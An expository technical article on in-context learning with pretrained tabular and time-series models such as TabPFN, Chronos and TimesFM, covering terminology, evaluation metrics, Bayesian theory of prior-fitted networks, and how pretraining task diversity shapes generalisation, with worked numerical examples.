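# In-context learning as a replacement for fitting a model to each dataset

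## What fitting a model to a dataset means, and what would replace it

In conventional statistics and machine learning, someone fits a new model to each dataset by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers set during training), until its predictions match the data. In-context learning instead gives a pretrained model examples from the new dataset as input, and the model makes predictions for that dataset while its parameters stay fixed. In-context learning became widely known through language models, and since 2022 researchers have built models that apply it to tables and time series.

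### Fitting a model to 200 house sales

Suppose an estate agent has a table of 200 house sales in one town. Each row gives a house's floor area, age, distance from the station and sale price. The agent wants to predict the sale price of a house that has not sold yet. The standard steps, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), are to choose a family of models, optimise the parameters on the labelled rows, tune the remaining settings, and evaluate the result on data held back from training.

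A very simple family is the linear formula price = b₀ + b₁ · area + b₂ · age + b₃ · distance, which has four parameters. Fitting it usually means finding the four values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual prices. Prior Labs, a company that develops a rival kind of model, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that gradient-boosted trees were the default for tables over the past decades. Such a model is a sum of many small decision trees, fitted one after another so that each corrects errors left by those before it. Fitting does not determine some of its settings, such as the number of trees and their depth, so the agent has to search for good ones.

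A careful agent first sets aside 40 sales for a final test and divides the other 160 into five parts of 32. For each candidate setting, the agent fits the model on four parts, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. This procedure, called cross-validation, takes 250 fits for 50 candidate settings, plus one more on all 160 rows with the winning setting. The agent then uses the 40 test sales to measure the model's error on houses outside the training data, and can price the unsold house. A model with settings chosen this way, often with several fitted models averaged into an ensemble, is called a tuned baseline. The agent has to repeat the whole procedure for another town whose data has different columns.

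### The same sales as input to a pretrained model

The alternative is to pass the sales with their prices, together with the unsold house, to a network that somebody trained beforehand on a large collection of other prediction problems. Everything the network receives for one prediction is its context. Each sale in it is a demonstration, an input paired with its correct output, and the unsold house is the query. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write D for the labelled sales and x for the query:

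- fitting: find parameters θ from D, then predict f_θ(x)
- in-context learning: predict q_φ(x, D), with φ fixed since pretraining

In the first line, the data affect the prediction only through θ. In the second, the data are also an input, and the network computes its answer in a forward pass, a single run from input to output. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) presented *TabPFN*, a model for tabular data, as a direct substitute for the fitting step. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network, a network trained on generated datasets to predict held-out labels from the labelled rows in its context.

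"One pass" is a slight simplification, because Hollmann and colleagues also reported results averaged over 32 passes on rearranged versions of the same table. The agent should still keep the 40 test sales separate, because a pretrained network isn't guaranteed to predict well for this particular town.

Most of these networks are transformers, the design also used in language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the first TabPFN, it is a whole row of the table, and in many forecasters it is a patch, a short run of consecutive values.

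Tokens exchange information through attention, which Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain as a weighted average. The network computes a query vector for the token it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. Comparing the query q with key kᵢ gives a score, and the scores become positive shares that sum to one:

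$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Take three sold houses whose scores against the unsold one are 2, 1 and 0. Their shares come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If they sold for 300,000, 260,000 and 200,000, the weighted average is about 281,000. A real transformer averages learned vectors instead of raw prices, and it repeats the operation through many layers (12 in the first TabPFN) with other computations in between. But the example does show how a network with fixed parameters can respond to new data. The parameters determine how to compare tokens. The shares, which the literature confusingly also calls weights, come out differently for every input.

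### What "zero-shot" means in language work and in forecasting

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, classified uses of a model by the number of demonstrations in the context. In its illustration, reprinted in the prompting survey *The Prompt Report* (2024), the zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction to translate English to French and the word "cheese". The one-shot prompt adds a solved example, "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", and the few-shot prompt adds several. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples for few-shot prompts. The weights stay fixed in all three cases, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training a pretrained model further on examples of the new task. Brown and colleagues noted that "zero-shot" had sometimes meant only that no weights changed, even with demonstrations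 in the prompt, and they avoided that usage as ambiguous.

In forecasting, "zero-shot" has come to have roughly the meaning they avoided. Chen and Wang define zero-shot forecasting as prediction without estimating any parameters for the target series. The model still receives the series' past values, perhaps 36 months of sales. They treat whether the series was already in the pretraining data as a separate question. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) is stricter and does not count results as zero-shot if the model saw the dataset in pretraining. In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that systems described as zero-shot can draw on very different evidence. Such a system can be a language model that continues digits written as text, a forecaster pretrained on time series, or a system that looks up similar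 series in an external store.

"Few-shot" also has more than one meaning. In *SEMPO* (2025), a paper on a small pretrained forecaster, it means further training on a small target dataset. In *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, Sen and Zhou (2025) use it to mean placing related series in the context with all weights fixed. By their own definitions, forecasters would call a tabular model that reads 200 labelled sales zero-shot, while language researchers would say it has 200 demonstrations. Defining zero-shot as no weight update and no demonstrations removes the confusion, provided the past of the series being forecast counts as part of the query.

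### How far the new data may lie from the old

A foundation model is a model pretrained once, on many datasets, for use on others. "Unseen data" can mean several things for such a model.

The mildest case is a new row or series, such as one more house in the same town or one more shop in a chain whose other shops were in the training data. Any fitted model has to handle this. The difficulty depends on how the tester chose the test rows. In an IID split, they are a random sample. In a temporal split, they come from a later period, when prices may have risen. In a grouped split, they belong to entities absent from training, such as a district with no recorded sales.

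Generalizing to a new dataset is harder, since the columns, their units and the relation between them may all differ. In *TimeGPT-1*, Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco (2023) argued that the classical forecasting test, which cuts each series at a date and scores forecasts of the rest, is too lenient for a foundation model, whose main purpose is to forecast new series. *Chronos* (2024), which introduced a family of pretrained forecasters from Amazon, accordingly reports results separately for 15 datasets that were also used in pretraining and 27 that were not.

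A dataset can be new to a model and still come from a domain the model was pretrained on. *SEMPO* therefore takes its test data from domains that pretraining did not include. For example, a model trained on electricity and retail data might have to forecast hospital admissions. For a network pretrained only on generated tables, such as TabPFN, every real domain is new. Its performance then depends on whether the generator produced anything resembling the table it is given.

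To test GPT-3 on new kinds of task, Brown and colleagues devised some that it was unlikely to have met directly, such as unscrambling words and using an invented word after a single definition. Tabular models and forecasters handle a much narrower range of tasks. The first TabPFN could classify rows but could not predict a price, whatever the context held. For time series, Prior Labs uses a specialised checkpoint, a separate saved version of its model. Some new uses do not require retraining. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how a classification model and a regression model can together generate whole artificial rows by predicting one column after another.

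### Three senses of "replace"

The claim that in-context learning replaces fitting can be a claim about accuracy, about cost, or about cases where fitting hardly works at all.

The test of accuracy is whether the pretrained model predicts as well as a model fitted to the same data. Matching a tuned baseline is stronger evidence than beating boosted trees with default settings. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) claimed in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* that, on datasets it had not seen, Google's forecaster TimesFM came close to the best models trained separately on each.

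In-context learning can take less computing time than fitting a model to each dataset, even where the two are equally accurate. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasting 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor, 50 times faster from start to finish than the best task-specific point forecaster and 1,000 times faster than the best task-specific probabilistic one. The developer pretrains the model once for many users. Pretraining the first TabPFN took 20 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

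A fitted model needs only the query row to make a prediction, whereas an in-context model has to process the context as well. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* notes that the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows, so 20,000 sales need 10,000 times as many comparisons as 200. Suppose tuning and fitting take F seconds, and each prediction then takes p seconds with the fitted model and c seconds with the in-context model. The in-context model is faster overall for up to about F/(c − p) separate predictions. If tuning and fitting take an hour, p is 0.001 and c is 0.5, that is about 7,200 predictions. The break-even point is higher if one pass answers many queries together, or if software stores the intermediate results for the labelled rows and reuses them, as Prior Labs does. The comparison should also include the staff time spent building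 a model for each task, which Sen and Zhou name as a main drawback of the conventional approach.

Some datasets are too small to fit a model to. With 12 sales, the four-parameter formula has three rows per parameter, and each part in a five-fold cross-validation contains two or three houses. Chen and Wang make the same point about short time series. Brown and colleagues say that fine-tuning a language model typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. When data are scarce, a pretrained model can use regularities it learned in earlier training. To be useful here, it only has to beat whatever simple rule the user would otherwise apply, even if it is less accurate than models fitted to plentiful data.

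### Reading MASE and Elo

Forecasting papers often report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). MASE divides the average size of a model's errors by the average size of a naive forecast's errors on the past data. The plain naive forecast repeats the last value, and the seasonal one repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same month last year. For a season of m steps, the denominator, which *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) calls Q, is the average absolute difference between past values m steps apart. Setting m = 1 gives the error of the plain naive forecast.

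If past sales were 100, 104, 100 and 104, repeating the last value misses by 4 every time, so Q = 4. If a model then forecasts 102 and 103 for the next two months and the outcomes are 100 and 107, its errors are 2 and 4, which average 3, so its MASE is 3/4 = 0.75. A lower MASE is better. Because the units cancel, one can average the score over series of sales, temperatures and web traffic.

A score can exceed 1 even when the naive forecast would have done no better. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that the denominator often measures error on forecasts one step ahead, which are easier than forecasts a year ahead, so long horizons can push the score far above 1. Garza and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing by the seasonal naive error over the forecast period. By this measure, their model scored 0.727 on monthly series, the best in their comparison, but 0.852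 on hourly series, worse than the 0.733 for fitted boosted trees.

Comparisons across tables often use Elo, a rating that originated in chess. Every dataset, or every split of one, counts as a match between two models, and the ratings r are chosen so that

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_a-r_b)/400}}.$$

Two models with equal Elo ratings should each win half the matches between them. *TILE* (2026), a paper on tables that contain text, equates a lead of 100 points with an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points with 76% and 400 with 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so Prior Labs fixes the scale by giving a random forest with default settings 1,000 points. Elo also ignores the size of each win, so a model that narrowly wins nine matches in ten gets the same rating as one that wins them by a wide margin. Ansari and colleagues therefore also report a skill score, the average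 percentage improvement over the seasonal naive forecast.

### From GPT-3 to pretrained forecasters

Brown and colleagues made few-shot prompting prominent in 2020, when GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, sometimes rivalled fine-tuned models when given a few dozen demonstrations. The first TabPFN followed in 2022 and handled tables of up to 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical columns and 10 classes. Pretrained forecasters of this kind appeared in 2023, and *Reverso* (2026) counts TimeGPT, TimesFM and Lag-Llama among the first. *ForecastPFN* (2023) applied the prior-fitted approach to time series by training on generated series. Later versions mainly expanded what fits into the context. TabPFN's limit rose from 1,000 rows to 10,000, then 100,000, and in May 2026 to a million, while Chronos-2 can use related series and external factors, such as planned promotions, along with the history of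 the series it forecasts.

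## How one forward pass can do the work of fitting

A prior-fitted network can predict for a new table without fitting because it was pretrained to do the same job on many generated tables. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and proved what an ideal network trained this way would output. The proof covers only the output, but other researchers have studied how a transformer's layers could compute it and found steps of familiar fitting algorithms there.

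### Training on generated datasets

The developer starts by writing a program that generates prediction problems at random. Each problem is a task, t, and the distribution p(t) from which the program draws tasks is the prior. For the house sales, a task could be one choice of the four coefficients in the linear price formula, together with a noise level. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task t from p(t).
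2. Use the task to generate a dataset of inputs and labels.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. The rows that keep their labels form the context D, and each hidden row supplies a query x and its true label y.
4. Run the network on D and x. Its output q_φ(y | x, D) gives a probability for every possible label.
5. Compute the loss −log q_φ(y | x, D) and change the weights φ slightly in the direction that lowers it.

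With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the network gave the true label a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Memorising labels doesn't help, since the program keeps generating new datasets. The number of labelled rows also varies between datasets, so the same network must handle both small and large contexts.

A price can take any value in a range, so the network can't give each possible price its own probability, as it can with labels. Müller and colleagues divide the range into buckets that are equally likely in the generated data. The network outputs a probability for each bucket, giving a bar chart of possible prices.

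### Why the best possible output is the posterior predictive

Training lowers the expected loss over everything the program can generate. One can compute this expectation by drawing D and x first and then averaging over the label y, given that D and x are known:

$$\ell(\varphi)=\mathbb E_{D,x,y}\big[-\log q_\varphi(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb E_{D,x}\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\,\log q_\varphi(y\mid x,D)\Big].$$

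Here p(y | x, D) is the true probability of the label under the generating program. Write p and q for the two distributions. The inner sum splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p\log q=\underbrace{-\sum_y p\log p}_{\text{entropy of }p}+\underbrace{\sum_y p\log\frac{p}{q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy does not depend on the network. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs p(y | x, D) for every context and query the program can produce.

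That probability is the posterior predictive. Written out over tasks, it is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt,\qquad p(t\mid D)\propto p(t)\,p(D\mid t).$$

The integral averages the predictions for the query under every task. A task gets more weight if the program generates it often and if it makes the observed data likely. Conventional Bayesian methods usually have to approximate p(t | D) again for each dataset, for example by drawing thousands of samples from it. A prior-fitted network never computes p(t | D) explicitly, and its developer needs only a program that can generate datasets, not a formula for p(t | D).

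The integral holds only if the query itself reveals nothing about the task, a condition Nagler (2023) spelled out in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Suppose the program generates both city and village markets, with different pricing rules, and very large houses occur only in villages. A very large unsold house is then evidence about which rule applies, so the weights should be p(t | x, D). The network's target is still p(y | x, D), and only the expression for it changes. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) proves that the difference between the two expressions vanishes for typical queries as the context grows, provided the posterior settles on a single data distribution.

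Müller and colleagues checked their theory on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then also treated properties such as the functions' smoothness as unknown, which removes the exact formula. The network came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations did, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

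### A coin that lands heads 7 times in 10

Suppose each task is a coin, and the program draws its probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1, a prior called Beta(1,1). The program simulates many coins, tosses each one eleven times and keeps those with 7 heads in the first ten tosses. The eleventh toss is heads for about 8 in 12 of the coins it keeps, or 0.667. A network trained on these coins therefore minimizes its expected loss by outputting 0.667 when the input has 7 heads in 10 tosses. That loss is 0.6365, compared with 0.6391 for outputting the raw frequency of 0.7, and the difference of 0.0026 is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

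The best answer is below 0.7 because a uniform draw produces more coins whose probability of heads is below 0.7 than above it. Most of the runs with 7 heads therefore came from coins that landed heads more often than expected.

For a general Beta(a, b) prior, the integral over θ after s heads in n tosses works out as

$$p(\text{heads}\mid D)=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as a + b extra tosses, of which a were heads. A program that draws from Beta(20,20) generates mostly coins that are close to fair, and the prior's 40 extra tosses outnumber the ten real ones.

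| Tosses in the context | Beta(1,1) prior | Beta(20,20) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 8/12 = 0.667 | 27/50 = 0.54 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 701/1,002 = 0.700 | 720/1,040 = 0.692 |

The two predictions differ by 0.127 after ten tosses but by only 0.007 after a thousand, so the choice of prior matters most when examples are few. Whether 0.54 or 0.667 is the better prediction depends on where the user's coins come from. For coins from a mint, 0.54 is probably better, but it may be much too cautious for coins from a magic shop. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes how a mismatch between the generating program and the real data can systematically distort a network's predictions.

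More data can't correct a prior that rules out the truth. If the program only ever generates coins with θ equal to 0.5 or 0.6, the posterior predictive for a coin with a true θ of 0.7 converges to 0.6. Nagler shows more generally that, under regularity conditions, the posterior predictive converges to the distribution within the prior that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. The range of pretraining tasks therefore limits what even a perfect network can learn from its context.

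### Where a real network falls short

For squared error, one can separate the network's own shortcomings from the uncertainty that any predictor would face. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, write the expected error of a network M in predicting the true value f(x) as

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}},$$

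where M_Bayes is the mean prediction of an ideal Bayesian with the same prior. Better pretraining can reduce only the Bayes gap, while the posterior variance falls only with more examples in the context.

A slightly inaccurate network does little harm on small datasets, but on large ones its own error can dominate. In the coin example, with the flat prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior variance of θ is 0.0171, which is the unavoidable part of the expected squared error. A network that outputs 0.70 instead of 0.667 adds only 0.0011 to it. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the variance is only 0.0002, and an output error of the same size would add about five times that much.

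The network's limited capacity is one cause of the gap. The proof that the network reaches the posterior predictive assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly, and Nagler points out that normally none does. At best, training then finds the weights that approximate it most closely on average over the generated datasets, and that approximation can be poor for kinds of data that the program seldom generates. Training is another cause, because it uses a finite number of datasets and, according to Nagler, never reaches the optimum for large networks.

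The theory also doesn't cover contexts longer than those in pretraining. Pretraining for the first TabPFN used contexts of up to 1,023 rows, so the loss never measured its output on a context of 5,000 rows. Nagler sees no reason to expect such a network to follow any Bayesian posterior at sizes not used in pretraining.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports more orderly behaviour in a related estimation problem. A pretrained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator in cases simple enough to compute. On longer inputs than those in training, the transformer's behaviour matched an alpha-posterior, which raises the likelihood of the data to a power α. If α were one half, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses would count as 350 in 500, and the prediction from the Beta(20,20) prior would be 0.685 instead of 0.692. The network would still be using the data in a Bayesian way, but with the wrong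 weight relative to the prior.

### What additional rows can and cannot correct

The first TabPFN keeps improving as tables grow beyond 1,000 rows. To explain this, Nagler sets the Bayesian motivation aside and treats the pretrained network as an ordinary statistical predictor whose settings were chosen in advance. Its error has two parts. The variance comes from the particular rows the user collected. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging over all the datasets of that size the user might have collected.

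The variance vanishes if the network's output becomes insensitive enough to any single row. If replacing one of n rows changes a predicted probability by at most a constant times n^(−α), then with high probability the prediction stays within about n^(1/2−α) of its average. This bound goes to zero if α is greater than one half. Nagler proves that for a transformer with one attention layer and any bounded weights and inputs, the deviation shrinks like 1/√n. The shares in attention sum to one, so each row's share falls as rows are added.

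The bias is harder to remove. An estate agent might price a house by averaging all sales within 500 metres. More sales make the average steadier, but if prices vary within the circle, the average will be off however many sales there are. The agent has to shrink the circle as the data accumulate. Nagler proves a similar result for any predictor of this kind: if its bias vanishes for a rich enough class of problems, then in the limit only rows close to the query can affect the prediction. Attention with fixed weights doesn't have this property, because distant rows always receive some share of the attention.

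Nagler tested these predictions on the first TabPFN with 500 simulated datasets of five features and two classes. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n. The squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the limit of pretraining, and then levelled off above zero. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each query (22 rows for a table of 1,000), the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows and the variance rose slightly. The theorem about attention covers a single layer, and the test used one kind of simulated data, so the levelling-off point may differ in later and deeper models. But the result explains how a network can keep improving on tables larger than it was trained for and still predict less accurately than a fitted model whose bias keeps falling.

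### Learning algorithms inside the layers

Other researchers asked whether transformers run something like a fitting procedure during the forward pass. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random linear functions of 20 inputs. Each context listed inputs with their exact outputs, followed by a query. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula, recovers such a function perfectly from 20 examples. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

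The network could not have reached this accuracy by memorising functions. It was trained on 32 million functions, and even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on other families of functions. On functions that used only 3 of the 20 inputs, the transformer did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, a fitting method that favours formulas with few non-zero coefficients. On small decision trees, it beat standard tree-fitting algorithms, which used no information about how the trees had been generated.

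von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism for the linear case. Gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly moving its coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Take a linear model with coefficients w, start from w = 0, and make one step of size η on the mean squared error of N examples (halved, by convention). The new coefficients are (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

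$$w\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

This has the form of attention, with the inputs xᵢ as the keys, the labels yᵢ as the values, and x as the query. It lacks only the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, so von Oswald and colleagues used a simplified "linear" attention that leaves it out.

Suppose the context contains the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 2, 4 and 6, and the query is 4. The true rule doubles the input, so the answer should be 8. The products xᵢ · x are 4, 8 and 12, and the sum of the labels weighted by these products is 8 + 32 + 72 = 112. With η = 0.2, the prediction is 112 × 0.2/3 ≈ 7.47. The same layer can subtract from each label the value predicted for its input. A second layer that repeats the operation on these remainders brings the prediction for the query to 7.96.

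Such a construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, and the trained weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs so that each step made more progress. Von Oswald and colleagues expected the finding to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

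### How far the two accounts agree

The Bayesian account specifies which output minimises the loss, and the algorithmic account describes a way of computing it, so both can be true of the same network. In linear regression they coincide exactly. Suppose the program draws the coefficients w from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and adds normal noise with variance σ² to the labels. The mean of the posterior predictive is then the prediction of ridge regression, which chooses w to minimise

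$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The penalty on large coefficients has the same role as the 40 imaginary tosses. A network can output the Bayesian mean by running enough steps of a solver for this problem, and any network trained to output that mean has to solve the problem somehow.

The mean alone doesn't give a full probability distribution. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, closed this gap for Gaussian processes. Let Y be the observed labels, G the matrix of similarities between the labelled rows, and k the vector of similarities between those rows and the query. The posterior predictive is a normal distribution with

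$$\text{mean}=k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad \text{variance}=\kappa+\sigma^2-k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k,$$

where κ is the query's similarity to itself. Both formulas require the solution of the same system of equations, once with Y on the right and once with k. Kang and colleagues constructed attention layers that run an iterative solver for both at once, one step per layer. A small network at the end converts the mean and variance into bucket probabilities. The error of the solver shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and the error from the buckets shrinks in proportion to their number.

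This construction also suggests why long contexts cause errors. Suppose a layer in the example with three labelled inputs has learned to multiply the sum by the fixed number 0.2/3 instead of dividing by the number of examples. If the context now lists each example three times, the sum triples and the prediction rises from 7.47 to 22.4. Further layers increase the error, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Kang and colleagues prove that the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When they trained networks on 64 to 128 rows and tested them on 40 to 200, the error of networks with unnormalised attention rose sharply outside the training range, while networks whose attention shares sum to one remained stable.

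Normalisation does not remove the problem entirely. With a fixed number of layers, the solver's error still grew with context size, although deeper networks and a wider range of training sizes reduced it. The algorithmic account explains what happens when a problem needs more steps than the network has, which the Bayesian account leaves open.

The agreement has limits. Kang and colleagues say their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and that ordinary pretraining may not find them. Most of the evidence for gradient descent also comes from small regression problems. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues that found significant differences between in-context learning and standard gradient descent in practical settings. The safer reading is that trained transformers approximate the Bayesian answer on problems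 like those in pretraining, and that an iterative solver has been shown to be one way they can do this in simple cases.

### Bounds on the error

Several theoretical papers of 2025 tried to quantify how much pretraining, context and depth a network needs. Their results depend heavily on what they assume about the problem. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, studied classification with a fixed, short context and a growing number T of pretraining tasks. They split the excess error into three parts: what the best network of the given size would still get wrong, how far training stops short of that network, and what the network gets wrong because it saw only T tasks. They assumed that the correct class probabilities vary smoothly with the whole context, and that training comes close enough to the optimum. The error then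 falls, up to logarithmic factors, like

$$T^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},\qquad d=(\text{features}+\text{classes})\times(\text{examples}+1),$$

where β measures the smoothness. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case under these assumptions.

With this exponent, the error falls very slowly as the number of tasks grows. With 3 features, 2 classes and 10 examples, d is 55, and for β = 1, halving the error takes about 380 million times as many tasks. Liu and colleagues note that real problems have more structure than this worst case assumes. They also proved the same rate for plain multilayer networks without attention, so within this theory the transformer has no advantage.

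Wakayama and Suzuki obtained a much better rate by using the fact that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Their network converts each example into m learned features, averages these over the context, and combines the average with the query. With N pretraining datasets of p examples each, they bound the Bayes gap, again up to logarithmic factors, by

$$m^{-2\alpha/(d_x+1)}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

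where d_x is the number of input features and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal prediction responds to changes in the examples. The length of the context no longer appears in the exponent. With 3 features, α = 1 and the best choice of m, halving the main term takes 8 times as many pretraining examples in total.

The proof requires bounded inputs, independent examples, and test tasks drawn from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. It also covers only networks that average all examples equally, which is a much simpler operation than ordinary attention. Wakayama and Suzuki therefore ran experiments with a standard transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems. A formula combining N and p explained 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes gap, while formulas using only N or only p explained 3% or less.

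In the same experiments, a network pretrained on a mixture of problem types needed only a few examples to predict nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian who had been told the type. The theory predicts this because the probability left on the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided each example favours the true type by some minimum amount on average.

Li and colleagues asked instead how large a network has to be to handle a broad class of functions. They constructed a transformer that computes n fixed features of each input and then runs Lasso on the examples in its context to find a suitable combination of the features. For bounded inputs and functions without too much rapid oscillation, its squared error after N examples is at most of the order of

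$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac nL+\frac{\log|\mathcal N_\varepsilon|}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of layers and |𝒩_ε| measures the size of the function class. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many examples, twice as many features and four times as many layers. Adding examples to a network of fixed size therefore stops improving the guarantee at some point. Like the construction for Gaussian processes, this one shows that suitable weights exist and leaves open whether pretraining finds them.

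Wakayama and Suzuki also considered a user whose inputs differ from those in pretraining, for example an agent whose houses are all larger than the generated ones. They proved that this difference can increase the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions of contexts and queries. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels still comes from the pretraining distribution of tasks, so the guarantee does not cover a town where prices follow a kind of rule the program never generated.

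## What the pretraining tasks must contain

The pretraining tasks limit what a network can learn from its context, so their number and variety matter. Researchers have measured the effects of both for simple functions such as linear formulas. Released models train on much more complicated mixtures, and the evidence about those comes mainly from developers who changed the training data and compared benchmark scores.

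### Why no method works on every task

Suppose each house has three yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a garden, and the label is whether it sold within a month. There are eight possible houses and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labeling them. The context lists seven of the houses with their labels, and the query is the eighth. Exactly two rules fit the seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth house. A method sees the same context under both rules, so it gives the same answer, which is right for one rule and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 256 rules, every method is right half the time.

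This is a small case of the "no free lunch" principle. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) cites the principle as the reason why test tasks must be related to the pretraining tasks. A method can beat 50% only if some rules occur more often than others and the method favours those. A network pretrained on the six rules that depend on a single feature can identify which of them applies from seven labels and get the eighth right. But it will fail on any rule that matches one of the six on the seven labelled houses and differs on the query.

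Fitted models have the same limitation. A linear formula favours straight-line relations, and a sum of small trees favours relations with steps. The user chooses between these assumptions when fitting, and can switch to trees if they do better in cross-validation. For an in-context model, the developer makes most of that choice in advance by selecting the pretraining tasks.

### How many tasks are enough

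A network can do well on a short list of pretraining tasks by memorising them. Suppose pretraining covered only four towns, where houses cost 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 per square metre. The network might use the context only to identify which of the four towns the sales came from. In a new town where houses cost 2,600 per square metre, it would then predict 3,000, however many sales the context contained. A network that had learned to estimate the price from the sales would predict 2,600.

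In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of linear-regression tasks in pretraining and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first uses only the pretraining tasks as its prior, and the second uses the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn. With enough tasks, the transformer's behaviour moves from the first predictor's towards the second's. The title calls this non-Bayesian because an ideal Bayesian predictor trained on a finite list of tasks would keep treating every new task as one from that list.

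Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, summarise the requirement as thousands of pretraining tasks for contexts of length 16 or 64. They note that later studies found very different numbers in other settings, so the figure doesn't apply to tables or time series. The requirement also grew with the number of inputs. These tests drew new tasks from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, so they don't show what happens with tasks from outside it.

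### How different the tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks from outside the pretraining distribution. Each task was a linear function of 10 inputs whose coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The pretraining tasks came only from a cap around a fixed pole. A cap of 90° is half the sphere, and a cap of 180° is all of it. They trained 12 transformers, with caps from 15° to 180°, on contexts of up to 50 examples, and tested each one on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the pole.

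With caps below about 120°, the transformers predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low everywhere, even for tasks almost opposite the pole, where nearly every coefficient has the reverse effect. When the labels contained noise with a variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

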